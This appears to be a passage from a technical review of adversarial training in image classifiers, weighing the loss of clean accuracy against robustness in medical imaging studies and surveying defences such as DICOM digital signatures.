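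*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker in this example doesn't always produce proper adversarial examples. If a diseased patient's strong feature is wrong, then once the attacker shifts the weak features, all the evidence points to a healthy patient and the most reasonable diagnosis has changed. It seems unfair to count the model's answer as a failure in that case. The objection doesn't apply to the other 90% of patients, whose strong feature still points to the right class after the attack.

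### Nonrobust features

The weak features in the example are *nonrobust features*, patterns that help predict the answer but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave them a formal definition. A feature g is any function that turns an image into a number. With y as +1 or −1, it is useful if it tends to agree with the correct label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

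$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\big] > 0 \qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful nonrobust feature helps a network predict the correct answer, but an attacker can alter it to indicate a wrong one. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that improves accuracy, so networks learn nonrobust features along with robust ones. Adversarial training suppresses the nonrobust features because of this vulnerability.

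To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, the team built a training set that looked mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 image, they picked a class at random, altered the image faintly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then labelled it with that class. A picture that a person would still clearly see as a dog might now be labelled "cat". The faint alteration was almost the only thing in the picture that matched its new label.

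A new network trained on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs, compared with 95.3% for training on the original images and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, the team gave every image in a class the label of one fixed other class, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network trained on this version still reached 43.7%. The faint patterns must therefore carry real information about the classes.

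The team also ran the reverse experiment, building images that kept mainly the features a robust network uses. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks, resisted manipulation fairly well.

Nonrobust features also help explain why an attack designed on a stand-in network often works on the original. Two networks trained on similar images tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so reversing those patterns misleads both.

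Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher constructed adversarial examples that use no nonrobust features, and that a little visible information may leak into the relabelled images. They also describe a setting in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust model exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one. Nonrobust features therefore explain why a particular network loses accuracy when it can no longer use them, but it doesn't follow that every possible network would.

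### The case against an unavoidable trade-off

In the worked example, the two classes overlap because some healthy patients have the same measurements as diseased ones. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) asked whether classes of real images also overlap. They measured the smallest distance between two images from different classes, defining distance as the largest difference in any single pixel. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest pair differed by 0.212 of the brightness range, nearly seven times the usual ε of 0.031. The smallest distance was at least three times the usual ε in all four datasets they examined, after they excluded a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

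They then proved that a model can achieve both goals if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a model assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. A genuine image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from all others. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest, so the model classifies it correctly both before and after the attack.

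But the proof requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, so it shows that a good model exists without showing how to train one. Separation is also a weak condition, because two different photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one pixel. The classes would nearly always be separated even if the labels were assigned at random, in which case no model could learn to predict the labels of new images.

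Yang and colleagues think accuracy falls because of what networks learn from limited examples. Their adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 correctly classified 99.8% of its training images but only 83.5% of new ones, compared with 93.8% of new ones for an ordinary network. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training images and 43.5% on new ones. The team then added *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on memorised details. On photographs of house numbers, dropout raised one TRADES network's accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% on unaltered images and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack. Dropout recovered only part of the lost accuracy, since the best ordinary network scored 96.7% on unaltered images.

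*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how even correct extra training examples can make a model worse. Suppose the right answer depends on feature A with a weight of 1 and not at all on feature B. A model that has learned nothing about either gives both a weight of 0. It is then trained on one correct example in which A and B are both 1 and the answer is 1. Many pairs of weights fit this example, and a method that selects the smallest ones will choose 0.5 for each. The error in A's weight has halved, but B's weight is now wrong by 0.5. If B's variance across patients is more than three times A's, the predictions get worse overall. Enough data would determine the correct weights and remove this kind of loss.

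Their remedy is *robust self-training*. An ordinary network first labels a large number of unlabelled images, and a second network then undergoes adversarial training on these together with the original ones. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with half a million extra images and a budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
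| Adversarial training | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images improved accuracy on both clean and manipulated images compared with adversarial training alone. But they also helped the ordinary network, which is the fairer comparison, and robust self-training still scored 4.6 percentage points lower than that network on clean images. When the permitted changes to each image were small enough, however, robust self-training was more accurate on clean images than ordinary training.

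Experiments have produced conflicting results on how more training data affects the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training images were few, mainly on handwritten digits, but reduced it as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank with more images. Both could be right. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which the gap first widens and then closes as data accumulate if the changes to the input are small, but never closes if they are large enough to alter the true answer. These results alone are not enough to predict how more data would affect the gap for a given medical dataset.

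Newer methods train the network to resist a narrower set of changes. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) attacked only the parts of each training image that a person or another network had not marked as important. This lets the network keep fragile but meaningful details, and they report higher clean accuracy with robust accuracy largely intact, especially when the attacker can make only small changes. They used photographs of everyday objects and birds. In a scan, the important part would be the lesion, which a capable attacker would also target, so I would want separate tests of attacks on the lesion before relying on the method.

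Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, focused on borderline training images, whose predicted class changes under an attack a tenth of the usual strength. Varying the strength of attacks on these images during training hardly affected robust accuracy, but a suitable strength improved clean accuracy. Their method therefore uses weaker attacks on borderline images and adds a term to the loss. They report a better balance between clean and robust accuracy than 14 recent methods achieve. Those methods are also forms of robust training, so the comparison doesn't show that theirs matches the clean accuracy of an ordinary network.

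### The best scores on standard benchmarks

Robust models are still less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models after years of work, which suggests that immature methods are not the only cause. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary models with 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses a standard set of four attacks and whose entries date from 2018 to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 93.6%. Its robust accuracy was 75.3% at a budget of 8/255, up from the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017. But the best ordinary model had a clean accuracy of 99.5%, so the robust one made about 13 times as many errors on unaltered photographs.

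| Benchmark and budget | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model | Average clean accuracy of the ten most robust models | Average loss compared with similar ordinary networks, all robust models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.7% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 96.1% | 74.9% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 91.0% | 77.9% | 8.5 points |

The last column better shows how much robustness itself reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have a different design. But Bunzel had to estimate about half of that column's baselines from related networks. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

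CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples and the distinctions between classes are finer. The average loss of accuracy is more than twice as large on CIFAR-100. Many diagnostic tasks also have few examples of each class and require fine distinctions.

Perfect robust accuracy may not be a sensible target at these budgets. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), earlier work on CIFAR-10 found that larger models and datasets improve robustness only up to about 90%, partly because some altered images fool people too.

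### Whether the replies hold in medicine

The argument from separation is weakest for faint findings. Suppose an early tumour makes no pixel more than eight brightness levels lighter than healthy tissue would be. With a budget of 4/255, an attacker could make the diseased and healthy images identical by darkening the first by up to four levels and lightening the second by up to four. No model could then classify both correctly, however much data it was trained on, though an ordinary model might still tell the unaltered images apart. For such findings, robustness does trade off against accuracy, and only a smaller budget can reduce that trade-off. A large, dense mass changes the image much more, so the loss of accuracy should mainly affect the detection of subtle disease.

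Measuring the distance between scans, as Yang and colleagues did with photographs, might not reveal this problem. Two patients' scans differ in anatomy by far more than eight levels somewhere, so the collection would appear well separated even if the sign of disease is faint. Yang and colleagues warn that their benchmarks are clean and curated, and that real tasks are likely to be much more complicated.

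Classes can also overlap completely. Some cancers in the Swiss screening data were found only after an apparently clear result, and some of those mammograms may have shown no sign of disease. Such overlap limits the accuracy of every model, robust or not. It also removes the guarantee that a perfectly accurate and robust model exists, although it does not by itself create a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

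Wrong labels cause a different problem. In their theory, Raghunathan and colleagues assume that every label is correct, but specialists often disagree about borderline scans. If a label is wrong, adversarial training also teaches the network the wrong answer for all slightly altered versions of the scan. Robust self-training could add to the errors because a network labels the extra images. Still, the method may suit hospitals, which tend to have many more scans than carefully checked diagnoses.

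Raghunathan and colleagues also argue that the trade-off isn't inevitable, because people recognise a photograph correctly with or without an invisible change. This argument works for cats and ships but is less convincing for mammograms, where radiologists miss some cancers, as the Swedish trial showed. If software can detect disease that people miss, some of its advantage might come from patterns too faint for people to see, and adversarial training could stop it from using them.

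Medical images contain useful nonrobust features. Mouton and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on five kinds of medical image, and networks that learned only from the faint alterations did much better than chance on all five. On tissue slides they reached a balanced accuracy of 59.2%, where guessing would give 11%. The experiment can't show whether these patterns reflect biology or quirks of how a laboratory prepared and scanned its slides. Suppressing them discards diagnostic information if they reflect biology, but if they are quirks, the model might have lost that accuracy at another hospital even without the suppression.

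## How much accuracy is lost on medical images

In published studies, adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered medical images by anywhere from 0 to 38 percentage points. Much of this spread comes from differences in the tests. Researchers who allow the attacker only minute changes tend to find small losses, and some favourable results depend on test attacks too weak to show whether a model resists manipulation. In the most careful comparison, which used a strong test attack and a limit of 4/255 on the attacker's changes, accuracy fell by 2 to 12 points.

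### Five benchmark tasks

Mouton and colleagues made that comparison on five collections from MedMNIST, a public library of small, standardised medical images. The collections contain tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices of organs and breast ultrasound. The team shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels and trained the same type of 16-layer network from scratch each time.

The researchers compared three networks on each collection. The first was an ordinary network, which could use any pattern in the images. The second was a nonrobust-only network from the relabelling experiment, which had learned only from fragile patterns. The third was adversarially trained using the TRADES loss with ε = 4/255 and β = 5. The researchers tried 12 to 32 combinations of settings for each network on each collection and used the same modern training techniques throughout, so poor tuning is unlikely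 to explain the differences.

They then tested the networks on unaltered images, on images degraded by blur, noise, compression and similar faults, and under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, with ε = 4/255. The published figures are most complete for two collections:

| Balanced accuracy | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, unaltered | 88.6% | 76.1% |
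| Tissue slides, degraded | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Tissue slides, under attack | about 0% | 57.5% |
| Retinal scans, unaltered | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, degraded | 27.7% | 60.9% |
| Retinal scans, under attack | about 0% | 59.0% |

On unaltered tissue slides, the error rate roughly doubled, from about 11% to 24%. The adversarially trained networks for the other three collections had a clean accuracy of 83.7% on chest X-rays (73.9% under attack), 74.8% on breast ultrasound (64.8% under attack) and 73.7% on CT slices (67.9% under attack). Doubling the budget to 8/255 reduced clean accuracy slightly further on every collection.

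The nonrobust-only network for chest X-rays reached 81.6% accuracy, only two points below the adversarially trained one, so nonrobust features alone were almost as useful for detecting pneumonia as robust ones. But they were useless under attack, and on most datasets they were barely better than guessing when the images were degraded.

These results come from a single network design, without pretraining, on images much smaller than any clinic would use. A mammogram reduced to 32 by 32 pixels would lose most of the detail a radiologist looks for. Mouton and colleagues expect similar trends in larger images and newer designs but did not test either.

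### Small budgets and small losses

The best-known evidence against a loss comes from Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) in Aachen. (The ECG attack is by a different Han.) In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, they trained 50-layer networks on 191,027 chest X-rays, 3,081 knee MRI slices and 6,691 small patches from lung CT scans. Basic adversarial training significantly reduced the AUC on the MRI and CT images. The gap was narrower on the X-rays.

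They then changed how the network handles ordinary and attacked training images. Many networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network to a standard average and spread. Attacked images produce different averages and spreads inside the network than ordinary ones do, so a single set of layers cannot fit both well. In *dual batch normalisation*, the network has a separate set of these layers for each kind of image and shares everything else. With this change, the team found no significant difference from ordinary networks in AUC, sensitivity or specificity on any of the three collections.

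There are several reasons for caution. Each pixel could change by at most 0.005 of the brightness range, or about 1.3 levels out of 256, a third of what Mouton and colleagues allowed. The main X-ray test set had only 202 images, and the team counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001, so they could easily have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the network with dual batch normalisation was slightly worse than the ordinary one at recognising an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partly collapsed lung tissue.

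The network's high accuracy on clean images comes from its layers for ordinary images, whereas Han and colleagues attribute its robustness to the layers for attacked images. In a hospital, however, images do not arrive labelled as ordinary or attacked. Sending every image through the layers for ordinary images may reduce protection, while sending every image through the other layers may reduce accuracy. The claim that robustness comes without loss of accuracy therefore needs to be tested with the network handling both kinds of image in the same way.

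A related group, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), found in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* that dual batch normalisation gave no more protection on tissue slides than basic adversarial training. They trained models to distinguish subtypes of kidney cancer and of stomach cancer, and tested them on patients from other hospitals. They compared convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, with *vision transformers*, which divide it into patches and learn how distant patches relate to each other.

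For kidney cancer, a convolutional network and a vision transformer with ordinary training both had an AUC of 0.96 on unattacked images. Under the strongest of three main attacks, AUC fell to 0.43 for the convolutional network and 0.83 for the transformer. Adversarial training raised these figures to 0.93 and 0.91, but it reduced AUC on unattacked images from 0.960 to 0.954 for the convolutional network and from 0.958 to 0.938 for the transformer. On the harder stomach cancer task, it reduced AUC on unattacked images more, from 0.782 to 0.754 for the convolutional network and from 0.768 to 0.737 for the transformer.

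But the largest budget in these attacks was 0.0015 of the brightness range, about a tenth of 4/255 and less than half a brightness level. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so saving the image would round the change away. In a separate test, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used a budget of 0.1, and every model, including the transformers, failed on many images. They did not test the range in between, which includes the budgets other researchers normally use.

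Later work also casts doubt on their conclusion that vision transformers are inherently robust. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a single faint noise pattern that significantly reduced the performance of several *foundation models*, large networks that developers train on huge datasets and then adapt to many tasks. The later journal version, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, reports that most pathology foundation models are vision transformers.

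Losses were much greater in a study with a larger budget. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues, 2025) used microscope images of brain tumours from 303 patients, cut into patches of 300 by 300 pixels. Its method first teaches a network to recognise which patches come from the same slide and the same patient, even when an attacker has altered them. With a budget of 8/255, clean accuracy on individual patches fell from 83.1% to 66.4%. When the network combined each patient's patches into one diagnosis, it was right for 46 of the 60 test patients, while the ordinary network was right for 54.

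| Study | Images | Budget (brightness levels out of 256) | Clean result, ordinary → adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Brain tumour patches | 8 | Accuracy 83.1% → 66.4% |
| Mouton and colleagues | Tissue slides | 4 | Balanced accuracy 88.6% → 76.1% |
| Mouton and colleagues | Retinal scans | 4 | Balanced accuracy 82.9% → 72.6% |
| Han and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 1.3 | AUC not significantly different, with dual batch normalisation |
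| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues | Stomach cancer slides | 0.4 | AUC 0.782 → 0.754 |
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues | Kidney cancer slides | 0.4 | AUC 0.960 → 0.954 |

The table can't isolate the effect of the budget, because the tasks differ and points of accuracy aren't interchangeable with points of AUC. But it does suggest that the last three rows aren't evidence that a device could resist changes of 4/255 without losing accuracy.

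### Image size and the meaning of ε

Mammograms of a realistic size are rare in this research. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) used 9,173 mammograms at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and smaller chest X-ray and lung ultrasound images. Their method trains the network on attacked images and penalises differences between its outputs for the original image, an attacked copy and a copy with altered contrast. They report no loss of clean accuracy on mammograms or X-rays and a small loss on ultrasound.

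The mammogram result is less impressive than it first appears because the model was trained against only very small changes. The training budget, ε, was 0.15, and the paper says ε is usually measured as the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). A length of 0.15 spread evenly over a million pixels alters each by about 0.04 of a brightness level. Changing every pixel by 4/255 would produce a length of about 16, more than a hundred times as much. If 0.15 instead refers to brightness levels per pixel, it is still less than a sixth of one level.

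Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suggest that high-resolution images are harder to attack, because even their ordinary mammogram network stayed above 50% accuracy until the test budget, ε, reached 5. Another possible explanation is how they measured ε. If ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, a larger image spreads that change over more pixels, so each one changes less. If ε instead limits the change to each pixel, a larger image gives the attacker more places to make changes and may well be easier to attack. Values of ε are comparable between studies only if the studies measure it in the same way.

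The loss of accuracy must also depend on the task and the data. In the same study, the X-ray networks trained with a budget of 2 lost no clean accuracy, while the ultrasound networks lost some with a budget of only 0.3.

### Data, network design and pretraining

The adversarially trained networks in Rodriguez and colleagues' 2022 study show how much the loss can vary within a single research project. The team trained networks with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers on three kinds of image. The table gives the difference in clean accuracy between the ordinary and the adversarially trained versions, in percentage points:

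| Images | 8 layers | 20 layers | 32 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 3.4 | 9.2 | 12.5 | 7.0 |
| Close-up photographs of skin | 7.4 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| Retinal scans | 17.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 | 6.5 |

All twelve ordinary networks were between 95% and 98% accurate, so a manufacturer could not have predicted these differences from their clean accuracy. The loss does not rise or fall steadily with the number of layers. The largest network lost only 6.5 points on retinal scans, so the 32-point loss is more likely due to unsuccessful training than to a limit set by the images. A manufacturer that trained only the 32-layer network could greatly overestimate how much accuracy must be lost to make a network robust.

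More training data also helped in Han and colleagues' experiments, but mainly when the network used dual batch normalisation. That network improved for most diseases as the training set grew from 1% to 10% and then to all of the chest X-rays. Basic adversarial training was hardly better with all the X-rays than with a tenth of them at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs or a collapsed lung.

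Pretraining can also reduce the loss of accuracy, and in one case it seemed to reverse it. Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Diagnostics*, took networks that other researchers had already made robust on everyday photographs, froze them, and trained only a new final layer to recognise broken bones in X-rays. The five robust networks were 97.6% to 99.2% accurate on unaltered X-rays, compared with 93.5% for an ordinary network. Under an attack with ε = 4/255, the robust networks were still 69% to 87% accurate, while the ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero.

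This is encouraging for hospitals with few labelled images, but it doesn't establish that robustness improved accuracy. The networks had different designs, which may explain why the robust ones did better. To avoid this problem, Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, and on photographs the ordinary ones were nearly always more accurate. Freezing the networks may also have disadvantaged the ordinary one, because it could not adapt its fragile features to X-rays. Najafi and colleagues would need to retrain it fully for a fair comparison.

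Ordinary pretraining on photographs made almost no difference to Malik and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which had a patch accuracy of 66.5% with it and 66.4% without it. The training method mattered much more. A network trained with a simpler version of the method, which ignored which slide and patient a patch came from, had a clean accuracy of only 44.8%, 38 points below the ordinary network.

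Vision-language models have much more extensive pretraining. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) adapted one with four billion parameters to answer questions about medical images, using nearly 89,000 image-question pairs from eight kinds of imaging. After ordinary training, it answered 95.4% of test questions correctly, but only 26.1% under attack. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean images to 92.8% and raised accuracy under attack to 82.3%. A version that wrote out its reasoning before answering lost a similar amount of accuracy on clean images and was 84.5% accurate under attack.

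Before any medical training, the same model had been 78.0% accurate on a clean test and 59.5% under attack. Ordinary training on medical images therefore made it more accurate and much easier to fool. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) suggests a similar pattern across medical foundation models. Two models fine-tuned to locate findings in an image dropped from 65.4% to 22.3% accuracy and from 69.2% to 29.0% when the images were altered. Medical models that answered questions without fine-tuning lost less than eight points. However, locating a finding is a different task from answering a question, and Gemini 2.5, also not fine-tuned for the questions, lost 36 points. The comparison by Pramana and colleagues is stronger evidence because the model and the questions stayed the same.

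*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that a vision-language model can gain robustness on 18 benchmarks of everyday images with little effect on its accuracy on unaltered images. The method relies on the layers responsible for robustness being partly separate from those responsible for this accuracy. It is worth trying on medical scans, but success on photographs is weak evidence that it would work for tasks that depend on faint differences in texture.

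### Outlining organs and tumours

Some diagnostic software does *segmentation*: it outlines an organ or tumour instead of naming a disease. Researchers usually score it with the *Dice coefficient*, which is twice the area of overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, divided by the sum of the two outlined areas. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0.

*Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) found that Dice scores on endoscopy images, skin photographs and heart scans fell as attacks grew stronger. In *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how to prevent this on CT and ultrasound images. They argue that adversarial training often makes outlines of clean images worse because it changes how much the network relies on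 coarse shapes and on fine edges. If attacks mostly disturb fine detail, for example, the network learns to neglect the edges it needs for a precise outline.

Lu and colleagues add small random noise inside the network during training. They also split each image into coarse structure and fine detail, and discard the diagonal fine detail, where noise tends to concentrate. They report better Dice scores on clean images and smaller drops under attack, and adding adversarial training improved robustness further. This suggests that some of the loss in segmentation accuracy is avoidable. Good Dice scores on clean images might still hide important errors, because a model that outlines a large organ well can miss a small tumour without lowering the score much.

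### How a weak test makes a defence look free

A poor test attack can make a defence seem to add robustness with no loss of clean accuracy. For this reason, researchers on adversarial robustness have adopted AutoAttack as a standard test, as *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) explains. It combines four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Three use the model's gradients. The fourth changes square areas at random and uses only the model's output, so it can still work despite gradient masking.

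In tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, measured accuracy depended heavily on the choice of attack. Their undefended 50-layer network for retinal scans was 95.2% accurate on clean images, 68.7% under a single-step attack, and 36.1% under an attack that took many small steps within the same budget. The adversarially trained version was 88.7% accurate on clean images and 68.0% under a many-step attack with twice the budget. A tester who used only the single-step attack might have concluded that the undefended network was about as robust as the defended one and 6.5 points more accurate on clean images.

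Even a many-step attack can be too weak to show how vulnerable a network is. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also adversarially trained a larger convolutional network. With their budget of 0.0015, a standard many-step attack changed its answer on 20% of image tiles, and AutoAttack on 42%. Their results with the budget of 0.1 are also suspiciously good. AutoAttack changed an ordinary convolutional network's answers on only 55% of tiles, while Mouton and colleagues' ordinary networks failed on practically every image with less than a sixth of that budget. The attacks on tissue slides may therefore have been far from the worst possible, in which case the transformers are less robust than they seemed.

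Some published scores under attack are too high to be the true robust accuracy. The network that Malik and colleagues trained diagnosed 46 of 60 patients correctly on clean images and 47 under an attack with ε = 4/255. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the attack must have missed errors it could have caused. It was designed to change the network's internal description of each image as much as possible, not to cause a wrong diagnosis directly. An attack on the diagnosis itself might have reduced the score considerably. This problem doesn't affect the measured fall in clean accuracy, so the study gives a better estimate of that loss than of the gain in robustness.

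Adversarial training may also protect a model only against the kind of attack used in training. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tried an attack that removes fine detail from an image instead of adding a small amount to each pixel. At its middle setting, the attack changed the ordinary convolutional network's answers on 68% of tiles and the adversarially trained network's answers on 76%, so the training gave no protection against it and perhaps made the network slightly less safe. Pramana and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their tests, which covered one family of attacks on the images and none on the text or the model's written reasoning.

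Accuracy under attack also depends on the perturbation budget, ε. In an early comparison on chest X-rays, *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020), adversarially trained models kept an average AUC of 0.88 on clean images, but their AUC under attack dropped sharply as ε increased. Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, report that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on skin images by 12% and blocked 58% of attacks. They don't state a budget, so it is unclear how strong those attacks were.

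### Degraded images and unfamiliar hospitals

Adversarial training may improve accuracy on unattacked images that differ from the training data. In Mouton and colleagues' experiments, it improved accuracy on degraded images by between 8 and 33 percentage points in four of the five collections, but not on chest X-rays. The gain was largest on retinal scans, where the ordinary network scored 27.7% on degraded images, little better than guessing among the four classes, and the adversarially trained network scored 60.9%.

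None of these networks had been trained on degraded images, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that such training could narrow the gap. Two other studies support this. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found that networks given only adversarial training remained sensitive to changes in contrast, while those also trained on images with altered contrast were generally more robust. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on a few examples from each of several medical fields. The model made fewer errors than earlier ones on both clean and degraded images, including the degraded MedMNIST images that Mouton and colleagues used. A manufacturer concerned about blurred scans rather than attackers should probably try these cheaper methods first.

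Artificial blur is also a poor substitute for the differences between real hospitals, laboratories and scanners. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) tested seven pathology foundation models on prostate cancer. Their accuracy was 20 to 27 percentage points lower across different slides than within the same slide, even without any attack. The models' internal representations of a tissue patch identified its slide 81% to 90% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. This suggests that the models had learned quirks of individual slides along with signs of cancer.

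If those quirks are fragile patterns, adversarial training might suppress them and improve accuracy on new slides, but no result here confirms this. In the closest test on real data, Han and colleagues used X-rays from a second institution, and their adversarially trained networks did slightly worse than the ordinary one on some diseases. The gains on degraded images therefore justify testing robust models at new hospitals, but it is too early to expect better results there.

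### Which diseases and patients lose most

An average loss of a few points can hide a large loss for one disease. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, showed this with everyday photographs. Their adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 93% on cars but only 65% on cats. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 67% on cars and 17% on cats. Both classes had the same number of training images, and ordinary networks did not show such a large gap. Adversarial training seems to reduce accuracy most on the classes that are hardest to tell apart.

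There are signs of the same problem in medicine. In Han and colleagues' study, adversarially trained networks were less accurate and less stable than ordinary ones at detecting pneumonia, which was present in only 2.4% of the X-rays. The loss in Pramana and colleagues' study also varied with the type of image. Clean accuracy fell by about 7 points on CT, 4.8 on retinal cross-sections and 3.1 on MRI, but rose by 1.6 on photographs of the retina and 0.6 on X-rays. Anyone relying on the overall loss of 2.7 points would greatly underestimate the loss on CT.

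None of these studies reports the loss separately by patients' age, sex or skin colour. Gerhart and Iyangar warn that attacks could worsen existing inequalities and say they paid attention to skin tone when preparing their data, but they give no results by skin tone. If adversarial training particularly affects rare conditions and faint findings, it could also affect patients who are rare in the training data or whose disease is harder to see, such as women with dense breast tissue. A manufacturer could check this on clean images alone by comparing sensitivity and specificity for each group before and after adversarial training.

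### Marketed devices

None of these experiments tested a diagnostic device that was on the market. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues name two commercial products that predict survival from tissue slides, Stratipath Breast and Histotype Px Colorectal, and presume from public information that both use convolutional networks, but they didn't attack either product. Rodriguez and colleagues name several products approved in the United States but ran their experiments on networks they had trained themselves.

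Outsiders could attack a marketed device if they could submit images and see its scores, although the strongest attacks need access to the model itself. Measuring the accuracy lost to adversarial training is harder, because it requires a second version of the product that differs only in that training, and in practice only the manufacturer has the data and code to build one. The published losses, from zero to 38 points, therefore describe research networks, and the loss for a commercial mammography system could be smaller or larger.

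## Defences other than adversarial training, and what they cost

A manufacturer can also protect a diagnostic model while leaving it largely unchanged. It can secure the route images take, refer suspicious images to a person, clean images before the model processes them, or combine many answers into one. A clinic can have a doctor read every image independently. Each of these defences stops only certain attackers. Some reduce accuracy on ordinary patients, and others cause false alarms or extra work.

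### Protecting the image on its way to the model

Hospitals store and exchange scans using DICOM, the international standard for medical images. Access control limits who can read, add or replace images in the archive. Encryption prevents an intruder on the network from reading or changing images in transit. Neither defence affects the model's accuracy.

Many systems lack these basics. For *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet in January 2026 and found 3,979 exposed DICOM systems after filtering out decoys. None used encryption, and all accepted connections from strangers. The researchers did not try to read or add images, but they note that an attacker can store falsified images on any server that doesn't check permissions. About half of the systems showed no sign of maintenance over five months, and warning the owners led to only modest improvement.

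A *digital signature* protects the image itself:

1. The scanner calculates a short fingerprint from the pixel values and other selected data.
2. It encrypts the fingerprint with a private key that only it holds, and stores the result in the image file.
3. The recipient decrypts the fingerprint with the matching public key, calculates a new one from the image it received, and compares the two.

If anyone changes even one pixel by one brightness level after an image is signed, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one. The check is not limited to small perturbations, so it also catches a tumour that somebody later added or erased. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) reports that Mirsky's team concluded that encryption and signatures were the most effective protection against their own attack on CT scans.

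DICOM has included digital signatures since 2001. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), the security part of the standard, describes a *creator signature*, which shows that the pixels haven't changed since the machine created the image. Manufacturers may support it but don't have to add it to every image. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) also describes a signature that the technician or physician adds when approving an image, to show that the pixels are the ones they saw.

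Signing a file can't reveal that the measurement was altered before the file existed, for example by a sticker on a camera lens or interference with a heart trace. A dishonest clinic may also control the signing equipment. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) points out that an attacker can also remove a signature. Nobody will notice the removal if the hospital accepts both signed and unsigned images.

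The diagnostic software would therefore have to reject unsigned images, but very few scanners could sign them in 2020. Patients whose scanner can't sign would lose the software's diagnostic help, even though the model is as accurate as before. One workaround is a small computer that signs images as they leave the scanner. It would not catch changes made between the scanner and that computer, which is where Mirsky's team put their device.

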